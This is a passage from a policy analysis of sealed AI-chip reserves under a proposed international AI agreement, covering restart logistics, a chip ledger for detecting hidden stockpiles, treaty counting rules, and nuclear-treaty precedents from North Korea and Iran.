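| 6 | 12.5% | 35% | 50% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% | 50% |

An agreement that halted improvements in chips would preserve most of the reserve's relative value, and physical ageing would become the main concern. Factories might also keep making the same models, which would make spares easier to find. Plan A, however, predicts an enormous expansion of computing power, so its sealed chips would probably fall far behind those in use.

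Companies disagree about how much this matters. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where electricity is scarce, an old chip can become uneconomic to run because a new one would earn more from the same power. One financial analyst told Gulf News that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. Yet Fortune (2025) describes eight-year-old Google AI chips that are still fully used. Old chips are worth running when people want more computing power than new chips can supply. A government that had just lost the chips it was using would be in that position, and the cost of electricity would matter little to it.

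Obsolescence would be more useful to a cheat. At 0.67 kilowatts each, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need about 330 megawatts. Chips eight times as efficient would provide the same computing power with only 42 megawatts, which is much easier to conceal.

The steep fall in prices would also tempt parties to fill the reserve with old hardware, and counting in H100-equivalents would not discourage this because the unit measures speed but not power use. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, and Nvidia rates a server with eight A100s at up to 6.5 kilowatts. A reserve of 10 million H100-equivalents made of A100s would need about 26 gigawatts to run, nearly four times as much as one made of GB200 racks. Negotiators could prevent this by limiting the kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

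The parties could also replace the sealed chips every few years with newer ones of equal total computing power, and use the old ones in ordinary data centres. After six years of steady efficiency gains, the whole reserve might need less than 1 gigawatt. But it would then be easier to power, so its owner could restart it sooner. If Plan A's safeguards required all new chips to receive a regular coded message from a rival, the rival could keep the reserve switched off. Factories would have to make some chips without this requirement, under close supervision, just for the reserve.

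### What a restart needs

A reserve of 10 million H100-equivalents fills about 55,600 racks at 180 per rack. The racks would draw 6.7 gigawatts at 120 kilowatts each. That is about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, close to the 0.7 implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the world's stock. Pumps, chillers and electrical losses might add a fifth, for a total of 8 gigawatts. Excluding this overhead, the American share would need about 5.3 gigawatts and China's about 530 megawatts.

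Finding that much electricity quickly would be difficult. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* describes the time a site must wait for power as the critical factor in decisions about new data centres. Destroying the running chips would free a lot of electricity, but under Plan A much of it would be far from the stored chips. Power freed at American data centres in Mongolia, for example, could not supply a reserve in Ohio. Older data centres at home would be more useful, particularly if their chips had been disabled remotely and the buildings were undamaged.

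The racks would also need a fast network. A cluster of 100,000 chips spans several buildings, and Salpekar and colleagues report that messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Engineers have to plan around these delays, so they can't connect racks wherever there is space. If the owner removed the storage drives before sealing, it would need new ones for about a million servers, since a GB200 rack holds 18 servers.

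Software could also make the chips hard to restart. Modern servers usually will not start unless their basic control software carries a valid digital signature, and some programs need licences that expire. A Chinese reserve of American chips might depend on a company that American law prohibits from helping. The owner should therefore store copies of all the software and make sure that the keys and licences work without contact with the manufacturer. The owner could check this during the annual tests by running the servers with no outside connection.

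Starting the training software takes only minutes once everything else works. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 chips took up to 10 minutes. They expected a failure every 18 minutes, which left 44% of the time for useful work. Their method raises that share to 80% by letting working groups of chips continue while a broken group restarts. Storing software of this kind with the reserve would therefore increase output as much as adding 80% more chips. The benefit might be larger at first, since hardware that had been off for years would probably fail more often in its first weeks.

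Finally, the owner needs trained staff. If each rack took 20 hours of work to inspect, refill, repair and test, China's 4,400 racks would take 88,000 hours. About 350 technicians could finish in 25 days of ten-hour shifts, but the United States would need ten times as many. Few of them would have worked on racks that had been out of production for years, so the owner would have to keep training people.

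### Ready halls and warehouses

The owner can keep the racks in a ready hall, where power, cooling and network cables are already installed, or in a plain warehouse. Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built in Memphis in 2024, is the best-documented guide to how much time a ready hall would save. xAI says it had 100,000 chips running 122 days after it started work, and doubled the number in another 92 days. Only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training, so most of the time went into preparing the building.

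The schedules below apply these times to China's 800,000 H100-equivalents. They assume that the owner breaks the seals on 1 January 2035 and that 10% of the hardware no longer works. In the warehouse case, four teams work at separate sites, each as fast as the team that built Colossus.

| Date | Racks in ready halls | Racks in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January (day 0) | Crews reconnect power and refill cooling systems | Crews start converting four empty factories |
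| 11 January (day 10) | Large-scale switching on begins | Sites still need power and cooling |
| 20 January (day 19) | First 100,000 H100-equivalents start training | No change |
| 5 February (day 35) | About 720,000 running | No change |
| 3 May (day 122) | Repairs continue | About 400,000 running |
| 3 August (day 214) | Repairs continue | About 720,000 running |

A reserve in ready halls could therefore be mostly running in five weeks, and one in a warehouse in seven months. The ready-hall dates are less certain because nobody has restarted so many stored racks. Widespread coolant leaks could delay the restart by months, but inspectors would have to plan for the possibility that well-rehearsed crews might start training on the first cluster in ten days, since the racks would already be in position.

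The warehouse dates are probably optimistic. xAI found an empty factory, brought in gas turbines on trailers when the grid could not supply enough power, and had new equipment and suppliers ready to help. A government whose agreement had just collapsed might be competing with every other country for turbines and transformers, possibly during a war. xAI says it was first told that its project, Colossus, would take 24 months. On that timetable, the warehouse reserve would not start until January 2037. The United States would have even more difficulty, because it would need 40 teams to restart its 8 million H100-equivalents at the pace of Colossus.

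Ready halls for all 10 million H100-equivalents, however, would cost about $67 billion if the building, power and cooling cost $10 million a megawatt, and they would stand idle unless the agreement failed. They would also let a cheater get a large cluster working within weeks, whereas converting four factories would be visible to satellites for months.

For many governments, it would make sense to split the reserve between ready halls and warehouses. China could keep 80,000 H100-equivalents in a 53-megawatt ready hall costing roughly $530 million, and the other 720,000 in a warehouse. Within about three weeks, the hall could run stored models for hospitals and other essential services, and its staff would gain experience with the old hardware before the rest of the racks arrived. The hall's chips would do little to win a race against a rival already running 500,000 hidden chips, so a government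 that feared such a rival would want more of its reserve in ready halls.

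## Counting sealed reserves and covert stockpiles in the ledger

A government has to estimate how many chips its rivals have hidden before it can decide how much of its reserve to keep in ready halls. It could start from a ledger, a shared record of how many AI chips have been made and where each one is now. Inspectors would subtract the chips they have found from the total made. The remainder would be some mix of bookkeeping errors and hidden chips.

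Nobody has built such a ledger, though Plan A would need one to locate the existing chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has one appendix on finding existing chips and monitoring them, and another on phasing in the agreement from present conditions. A ledger would suit an early phase, because governments can start counting before they agree on any limits. They could borrow the method from nuclear accounting, in which plant operators compare the material that should be on site with what they can find, and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

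### The ledger equation

Every chip that a factory has finished belongs under one of five headings:

made = running + sealed + in transit + destroyed or failed + unaccounted for

In an invented example, factories have made chips worth 200 million H100-equivalents, about the world's stock at the start of 2029 in *AI 2040*. Inspectors have found 169 million running and 10 million sealed. Owners have shown that another 20 million failed or were destroyed, and nothing is in transit on the day of the count. In millions, the ledger reads:

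200 = 169 + 10 + 0 + 20 + 1

A million missing chips would be enough for two secret projects of 500,000 each. But if the recorded production of 200 million chips is off by 0.5% in either direction, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to two million, even before counting errors in the other entries.

| Entry | Millions of H100-equivalents | Typical error (assumed) | Error in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
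| Made | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Running | 169 | 0.1% | 0.17 |
| Sealed | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Destroyed or failed | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Unaccounted for | 1 | From the four above | 1.4 |

If the errors are independent, the error in the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.4 million. A gap of a million or more would then appear about a quarter of the time even if nobody had hidden any chips. To cut that to about 2%, inspectors would need to know production to within 0.2% and losses to within 1.25%. They might also find a negative gap, which would mean some owners had counted chips twice or declared fakes.

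Nuclear accountants have tolerated larger gaps. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired since 1944. The books showed 2.8 tonnes more than staff could find, or 2.5% of the 111.4-tonne total. That would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each, but the most likely explanations were poor measurements and plutonium stuck inside equipment. Chips should be easier to account for, because they are separate items with serial numbers.

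Even so, inspectors would have to decide when a chip counts as made. Factories cut many chips from each silicon wafer and reject those that fail a test. Suppose a factory produces chips worth 62.5 million H100-equivalents in a year, rejects 20%, and ships the other 50 million to customers. A manager who reported rejecting 21% could divert working chips worth 625,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the staff destroy the rejects.

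Converting chips into H100-equivalents can also create a gap. If one model made up half of the 200 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors rated it 1% slower than the manufacturer did, the count would be a million short even if no chips were missing. The parties should record individual chips by serial number and convert them only at the end, using one agreed list of ratings.

Small clusters are another source of error. MIRI's draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, so the ledger would need a separate estimate for these chips. Most of the owners would be universities and small companies, but a government could also split up a covert stockpile to stay below the threshold. It would need 62,500 such clusters to hide a million H100-equivalents, and it would have to regroup the chips before it could do much training.

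The easiest way to cheat would probably be to report working chips as broken. Published failure rates differ several-fold, so an owner who falsely reported 5% would not stand out from one who honestly reported 3%. If owners of the 169 million running chips overstated their losses by two percentage points, they could remove 3.4 million chips from the ledger in a year. As with failed chips in a reserve, inspectors would have to watch the owner destroy each chip before it was removed from the ledger.

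Accounting for chips gets harder as the stock grows. Under Plan A there would be 20 billion chips by 2033, a hundred times as many as now, and an error of 0.5% would be 100 million chips. To keep the error to one million, inspectors would need records accurate to 0.005%. That seems possible only if every new chip is entered in the ledger at the factory and somebody signs for it each time it moves. The uncertainty about older chips would then not grow much, and it would shrink as those chips wore out.

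### Verified counts and estimates

A sealed reserve and a covert stockpile need different kinds of entry. For a reserve, the ledger can give the exact number of chips, an owner, an address and the date of the last inspection. The entry for a covert stockpile is an estimate with a range, which analysts derive from production records, evidence of smuggling and intelligence. The stockpile's location is unknown, and its supposed owner will deny having it.

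| | Sealed reserve | Covert stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 800,000 | Perhaps 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Owner | China | China, if it exists |
| Location | Named warehouses | Unknown |
| Evidence | Seals, serial numbers, tests | Missing chips, court cases, spies |
| Who accepts the figure | All parties | Usually only the accuser |

The parties could not agree on a figure for covert stockpiles, and a government would be reluctant to explain how its spies had estimated one. So the shared ledger should contain only the line for unaccounted chips, while each government keeps its own estimate of what its rivals are hiding. If an official added counted and estimated chips together and announced that China had 1.8 million in reserve, that total would be partly a guess.

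Remote monitoring would not reliably distinguish a sealed reserve from a covert stockpile. Scher and Thiergart discuss features built into chips that would confirm a chip's location from a distance, but a chip without power can't respond to a location check, whether it is in a sealed warehouse or a secret one. Inspectors would have to visit the reserve to confirm that an unpowered chip is there.

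The world total also doesn't show who has the missing chips. Inspectors could calculate a balance for each country by adding the chips made there to those imported, then subtracting exports, losses and the chips they have found. This works badly for smuggled chips, because the last reliable record might name a buyer in Malaysia when the chip is in Shenzhen. The unexplained gap would then appear in Malaysia's balance instead of China's.

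### Estimates of what China could hide

Astral Codex Ten says governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 3 million untraced in the example. Plan A's designers expect China to be able to hide fewer than that. Their median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%.

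In the example, 0.5% is a million chips, which equals both the unaccounted line and the assumed error in production records. The ledger alone would therefore not reveal a successful Chinese diversion of the size the designers think most likely. The range for such a diversion is 200,000 to 2.8 million chips. To stay five times ahead of China after a collapse, the United States would need a total reserve of 2.5 million chips at the low end of that range and 35 million at the high end.

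The designers also give their median estimate as 1.5 million chips, which implies a world stock of about 300 million by the time the deal starts. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the project. They think an American project could divert a similar amount, though they have studied that case less, and they consider it possible that neither country would try. According to Astral Codex Ten, the designers calculate that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion even if it hid the full 1.5%.

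Larsen thinks further work could significantly improve the estimates of covert projects. The best evidence so far concerns smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

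Epoch AI estimates that the 300,000 is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of around 1.2 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate would bring China's total to nearly 1.9 million, about a third of it smuggled. The smuggled share would be about a fifth at the low end of the range and well over half at the high end.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used procurement, trade and company records to trace particular routes. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023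 and 2025.

The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 440 chips, bringing the total for the two groups to about 500. That is less than 0.1% of the median estimate for all smuggling. Investigations like this are very useful for finding the middlemen, whose records might lead to many more chips, but adding up the known cases would give a total that is far too low.

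Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, gave a higher figure in *No Red Flags*, writing in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be about 2.1 million H100-equivalents at 0.7 kilowatts each, or about 1.2 million at 1.3 kilowatts each, the figure for an older H100 server. Some of the difference from the April estimate is probably real growth, since nearly another year had passed, but the choice of conversion alone changes the total by almost a million.

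Many smuggled chips are probably serving customers in ordinary data centres, where inspectors would find them easily, so they would not count as a covert stockpile. Such a stockpile could also include Huawei chips that never crossed a border. If China declared two-thirds of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, 220,000 would remain hidden at the median, and between 97,000 and 533,000 over the whole range. Hiding a tenth of a year's production by Huawei would add 54,000. These figures are for 2025 and 2026, and a government signing a deal in 2029 would have to assume that both sources had grown.

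The IAEA faces a similar problem when it judges whether a country has undeclared nuclear material. It compares the country's reports with its own inspectors' findings and with other information, such as open sources and reports from other governments. A chip agency could do the same, but it would have to check whether its sources were independent. Two analysts who had read the same indictment would probably agree, so their agreement would add little evidence.

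### Rules for counting a reserve against a ceiling

If an agreement limits how many chips each party may have, negotiators also have to decide whether sealed chips count toward the limit. This would matter most in Larsen's variant of Plan A, which mainly limits computing power. For example, a party with a ceiling of 12 million H100-equivalents might want to seal 3 million.

| How the reserve counts | It can run | After opening the reserve | What the rule rewards | Main abuse |
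|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 9 million | 12 million | Running every chip | Hiding a reserve instead of declaring one |
| Under a separate limit | 12 million | 15 million | Filling the reserve to its limit | Relabelling chips or stretching repairs |
| At 40%, for slow restart | 10.8 million | 13.8 million | Storage that looks slow | Secretly preparing a quick restart |
| Not at all | 12 million | 15 million or more | Sealing as many as possible | Building a huge reserve for a breakout |

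Counting the reserve in full gives the other parties the most protection, because opening it never takes the owner above the ceiling. But every sealed chip displaces one that could be earning money, so ministers would face pressure to keep the reserve small. Full counting would also conflict with Plan A's shares. In the earlier example of a 15-million cap on running chips, the United States could run 5.25 million, but its share of a 10-million reserve would be 8 million, more than its whole allowance.

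Raising the American ceiling to 13.25 million would make room for both. But the United States could then break its seals and run all its chips without exceeding the limit, so negotiators would need a second, lower limit on the number of chips in use.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Soviet-led alliance 20,000 tanks each, of which no more than 16,500 could be in active units. The other 3,500 had to be in designated storage sites, each with a continuous fence and at most three gates for equipment. A tank stored anywhere else counted as active, so moving it to an ordinary depot did not free up room under the 16,500 limit.

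The treaty also restricted how armies could use the stored equipment. They had to give 42 days' notice before taking it out and normally had to return it within another 42. Neither alliance could have more than 550 stored tanks out at once under this procedure. For repairs, an army could remove up to a tenth of the tanks at a site without notice, or up to ten if that was fewer.

These rules would transfer to chips quite well. An allowance of ten racks would be enough to test a batch of eight, and would release only 1,800 H100-equivalents at a time from China's 4,400 racks. A notice period of 42 days is longer than the 35 days a ready hall might take to be mostly running, so an owner who obeyed the rule would give the others time to prepare before breaking a seal.

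Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. It then reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that their equipment was exempt. NATO objected, and the Soviet government agreed in 1991 to make up for the exempted equipment with further cuts. If a chip agreement exempted military, medical or scientific computers, it would encourage states to reclassify their chips in the same way.

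New START had a similar pair of limits. Each country could have 800 launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 700 could be deployed. The extra hundred allowed for equipment under repair, such as the missile tubes of a submarine in dock. To get below the total, the United States converted 56 submarine tubes and 41 bombers so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. An owner of AI chips could similarly cut the network links on some of them, stop counting them, and repair the links later.

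A discount for readiness would depend on how long a reserve takes to restart. One possible weight is 1 − T/H, where T is the restart time and H is how far ahead the parties want to be safe. If H is a year, a reserve in a ready hall that takes 35 days to restart has a weight of 0.90, and one in a warehouse that takes 214 days has a weight of 0.41. China's 800,000 sealed chips would then count as 723,000 if kept in ready halls, or 331,000 if kept in a warehouse.

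China could run another 392,000 chips by choosing the warehouse, which would give it a strong reason to store turbines nearby and train its crews in secret. Inspectors could use the shortest credible restart time, but the parties would argue about that figure whenever somebody built a power station near a storage site. New START contained a crude discount of this sort. It counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The rule was simple to apply, and it gave both countries a reason to keep bombers.

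The treaty did not count stored warheads. Each country could deploy 1,550, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 1,900 more in reserve. This was tolerable because a warhead needs a missile or bomber to deliver it, and the treaty limited those. Stored chips similarly need a data centre with enough power, so leaving the reserve out of the count might be acceptable if the agreement capped the total power capacity of data centres, including empty ones. Without such a cap, a party could keep 30 million sealed chips beside its 12 million running ones and more than triple its computing power by opening them.

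Separate limits seem best for most agreements, despite the disputes they would cause about labels. A reserve serves a different purpose from the running stock, and Plan A would divide the two in different proportions, so negotiators would need a separate number for each anyway. They could adopt the European treaty's rule that anything outside a designated store counts as active.

### When a chip changes status

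Under New START, every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each country generally reported changes in status within five days. A chip ledger could follow the same routine. Changes that the owner does not report, or that inspectors doubt, are harder to handle.

Suppose 44 racks disappear from the Chinese store without notice. Inspectors should immediately move the racks' 7,900 H100-equivalents from the sealed line to the unaccounted line and count them against China's running limit. If China then presents the racks and the serial numbers match, inspectors can restore the entry. China would gain nothing by delaying, because the missing chips would be treated as running until then.

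If inspectors find genuine chips that no longer work, those chips move to the ledger's failed line once the owner has destroyed them. Fakes are more serious, because inspectors who check only a sample have to assume that there are more. If they found 3 dummy racks in a sample of 290, the best estimate for all 4,400 racks would be about 45. The true number could plausibly be between 9 and 130, or 1,700 to 24,000 H100-equivalents. The ledger would have to give a range for that store until inspectors had examined every rack.

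If the owner refused inspectors access to the store, the count would become less reliable each day, even though nobody had found anything wrong. The ledger should keep the old figure and the date of the last visit. Once the deadline for the next visit passed, the parties would have to count every chip in the store as running.

The arithmetic can be misleading when inspectors discover undeclared chips. If they find 300,000 in a Chinese factory, the number of chips unaccounted for worldwide falls from a million to 700,000, but other governments should probably raise their estimate of how many are still hidden. Before the discovery, the whole gap might have been an error in the production records, whereas now they know that China, or somebody in China, has been hiding chips.

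### Declaring chips late

A government may also find the missing chips itself. The Chinese government, for example, might discover several years into the agreement that a company had been running smuggled chips in a disused mine. If it expected a penalty for declaring them late, it would be tempted to keep quiet. But if late declarations carried no penalty, a government could hide chips on purpose and declare them only when inspectors were about to find them.

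Chemical disarmament has a precedent for leniency. Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 without declaring any weapons. In late 2002 it found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in old bunkers. It declared the stockpile the next year, accepted foreign help, and finished destroying it by 2007. Punishing Albania would have discouraged other governments from searching their own bunkers. But Albania was a small country with nothing to gain from the weapons, whereas a government that found 500,000 AI chips would have good reason to want them.

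A sensible compromise is a first-year amnesty, during which a party could add chips to its declaration without explaining how it got them. The United States would have to promise not to use the declared serial numbers to prosecute the traders who sold the chips, or the Chinese companies that bought them would stay silent. American officials would dislike forgiving people who broke export controls, but giving up a few convictions to learn the locations of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips seems worthwhile.

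After the first year, a party that declares hidden chips should lose them but face no other penalty. If it could add them to its reserve, it could increase its share by hiding chips and declaring them late. The amnesty should end for any site once inspectors have asked to visit it.

Penalties for chips that inspectors find would have to be much heavier. Suppose a hidden chip is worth as much to its owner as a sealed one, inspectors discover the stockpile with probability p, and the owner then loses the hidden chips and forfeits F sealed chips for each of them. Hiding gains one chip with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p, so it doesn't pay if:

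F > (1 − p) / p

With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the owner would have to forfeit more than three sealed chips for every hidden one. Hiding 500,000 chips would therefore have to mean forfeiting more than 1.5 million, but China's share of a 10-million reserve is only 800,000. Forfeiting that whole share would be enough only if the chance of discovery were above 38%. The parties might therefore need other penalties, such as a lower limit on running chips. Hidden chips would also probably be worth more than sealed ones because the owner could use them at once, so the penalties would have to be heavier still.

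### Objections to counting

The National Institute for Public Policy objected in July 2026 that governments cannot count and cap AI. This is largely true of models and algorithms, but a ledger counts only hardware, and arms control has often worked in this indirect way. New START's limits on launchers and bombers were useful even though some bombers were more dangerous than others.

The objection becomes stronger over time, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. If efficiency doubled every year, 500,000 hidden chips could do as much after five years as 16 million could at the start. According to Astral Codex Ten, a dangerous AI might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Parties that distrust each other could then no longer rely on inspection to make an agreement work, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. So a chip ceiling would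 have to fall as algorithms improved, or the agreement would have to achieve its purpose before inspection stopped being enough. Counting sealed reserves would stay useful for longer, because if the parties share their methods, a party with five times as many chips keeps that advantage as algorithms improve.

Mauricio Baker, who later led the study that described six kinds of evidence for verification, compared AI with nuclear arms control in 2023. Baker concluded that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI development on thousands of specialised chips to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before. The preparation would include affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Baker also recommended building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if governments later became willing. A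 ledger that began with new chips from a few factories would fit this advice, although it would miss most older chips in its first years.

In August 2026 the commentator Mark Daley objected that nobody can prove an absence. That is true of covert stockpiles, and nuclear inspectors have had to work within the same limit. When South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, IAEA inspectors went through the records of its enrichment plants. They reported finding no indication that its declaration was incomplete, which is weaker than saying it was complete. Other governments accepted the finding, partly because South Africa had opened its sites and had little reason to lie.

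Inspections that find nothing make a covert stockpile less likely but do not rule it out. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has one, and that inspectors and spies together would have a 50% chance of finding it each year. After one year without a discovery, the government's estimate should fall to 11%, and after three years to 3%.

This is too optimistic, because a site that escaped notice in the first year is probably better hidden than average. Suppose instead that a quarter of possible sites are impossible to find, while the others have a two-thirds chance of discovery each year. The first-year probability of discovery is still 50%, but after three clean years the estimate is 6.5%, and it cannot fall below 5.9% however long inspectors search. A government that could not accept that risk would have to plan its reserve for a stockpile near the top of the plausible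 range, even if inspectors had found nothing for a decade.

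## What happens to the reserve when a party leaves

A country needs its sealed reserve most on the day the agreement ends. An orderly exit would have five steps: the departing government gives notice, the parties wait, someone decides that the agreement is over, the parties unseal their reserves, and they shut down their running stock. Nuclear treaties contain usable clauses for the first two steps but much less for the other three. The best precedents for those three are North Korea and Iran, which took nuclear material or equipment back out of monitored storage.

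### Notice and the waiting period

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but it can leave even if nobody accepts its explanation. New START had almost the same clause, but because it had only two members, a withdrawal by either would have ended the treaty.

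MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, repeats the wording about extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

| Agreement | Notice | What the leaver must do first | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Explain its reasons | Treaty continues |
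| New START | 3 months | Explain its reasons | Treaty ends |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Give up or disable its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment | Agreement continues, and others may use force to stop the leaver building superintelligence |

The MIRI researchers say their conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. The conditions make sense for an agreement meant to stop anyone, member or not, from building superintelligence. But they would eliminate a sealed reserve just when its owner wanted to use it. Negotiators who wanted insurance would instead need a clause guaranteeing every party access to its own sealed chips once the notice period ended.

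The agreement would also have to specify who supervises a party's departure. *Article XV*, a version of the clause on the website for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this job to an international agency. The longer draft also gives it to the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. If China left, American officials would then help oversee the removal of its chips.

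Chip factories complicate the waiting period. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It warns that a country might join, build a chip supply chain under the treaty's protection, and then withdraw. If its factories shipped 50 million H100-equivalents a year, as in the ledger example, they would match a 10-million-chip reserve in 73 days. Inspectors would therefore have to stay at the factories until the notice period ended, and the parties would need to agree on what to do with chips made in the meantime.

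Three months' notice is longer than the 35 days it might take to get most of a reserve running in ready halls, but much shorter than the 214 days it might take for one stored in a warehouse. An owner whose reserve is in a warehouse would want a long notice period, because it could bring in turbines and train crews during that time without breaking a seal. Its rivals could do the same, so a long notice period would help whichever side had prepared least.

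A government can also stop cooperating without giving notice of withdrawal. In February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending New START, although the treaty had no clause allowing suspension. Russia refused inspections and stopped exchanging data, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. Under a chip agreement, this could not be allowed to continue for long, because without inspections nobody would know whether the seals were intact. A simple remedy would be to treat a party that shuts out inspectors as having given notice that day.

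### North Korea's fuel rods

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. They contained roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least three bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms each. North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on 21 October 1994. Under it, North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that could extract the plutonium, in return for a promise of fuel oil and two modern reactors. American technicians helped pack the rods into steel canisters in a cooling pond, and IAEA inspectors sealed the canisters and monitored them with cameras.

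The arrangement lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and in November the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency asked for talks instead. North Korean staff began taking the equipment out themselves on 21 December, broke the seals at the pond the next day, and expelled the last inspectors on 31 December.

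On 10 January 2003, North Korea said it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following day. It argued that it had already served nearly all of its three months' notice in 1993, when it announced its withdrawal and then suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. The other members never settled whether the 2003 withdrawal was valid. At a later treaty meeting, the chairman avoided the question by taking custody of North Korea's nameplate.

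Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon in January 2004 and saw that the pond no longer held the rods. His hosts told him they had started extracting the plutonium in mid-January 2003, about three and a half weeks after the seals were broken, and had finished with all the rods by the end of June. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

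The seals therefore worked, and the other governments learned of the breach at once, but they had no effective response ready. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February, 52 days after the breach. The Council discussed it on 9 April, day 108, and took no action. The United States sent 24 bombers to Guam and joined talks in Beijing, while preparing for and then fighting a war in Iraq. On the same timetable, most of a chip reserve in ready halls would have been running before the board voted.

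### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when it signed a nuclear deal with six world powers on 14 July 2015. The deal let it keep 6,104 in place. Iran moved most of the others, more than 13,000, into storage at its Natanz plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. They included about 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m model. Iran could take machines out only to replace ones that had failed. Supporters expected these limits to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

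President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was withdrawing from the deal, and since the deal had no withdrawal clause, there was no notice period. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, hoping that European countries would make up for the renewed American sanctions. It then began exceeding them in steps about 60 days apart, announcing each in advance. In autumn 2019 it started taking advanced machines out of storage and reinstalling them in a pilot plant. In November 2020 it began enriching uranium with 174 IR-2m machines in the main underground hall, and by the end of 2021 it had installed about 1,000 of them there.

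Iran's stored centrifuges are the closest precedent for using a sealed reserve as insurance. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran returned to machines it had kept under monitoring. It took two and a half years to get the first IR-2m centrifuges running underground, mostly because it wanted to bargain. Stored machines helped it bargain because it could bring them back a few at a time. An owner of AI chips could similarly unseal a tenth of its reserve and offer to reseal it if the other side returned to the agreement.

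Monitoring grew weaker as Iran installed more centrifuges. On 23 February 2021 Iran ended the extra access that the deal had given inspectors. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran did not hand over the footage. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras, and the IAEA later said that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and parts Iran was making. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. Talks that began in Vienna in 2021 failed to revive the deal. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later.

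North Korea started using its stored material within a month, while Iran waited more than a year after the American withdrawal before taking its advanced machines out of storage. The difference came from what each government wanted, so planners cannot rely on a typical delay. For chips, it is safer to assume the shortest delay the hardware allows.

### Who may declare the agreement dead

The critic of the AI Futures Project who faulted Plan A for having no way to settle disagreements cites a scene set in 2031. In it, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want it banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes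 this way. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure that is meant to produce different results from those raw power would.

The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Two parties with equal votes can deadlock, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. A co-author of the plan replied that even without such rules, research transparency and mutual vulnerability would significantly improve on the present situation. That may be true while the agreement is working, but it wouldn't help an official in a crisis determine whether the agreement still exists.

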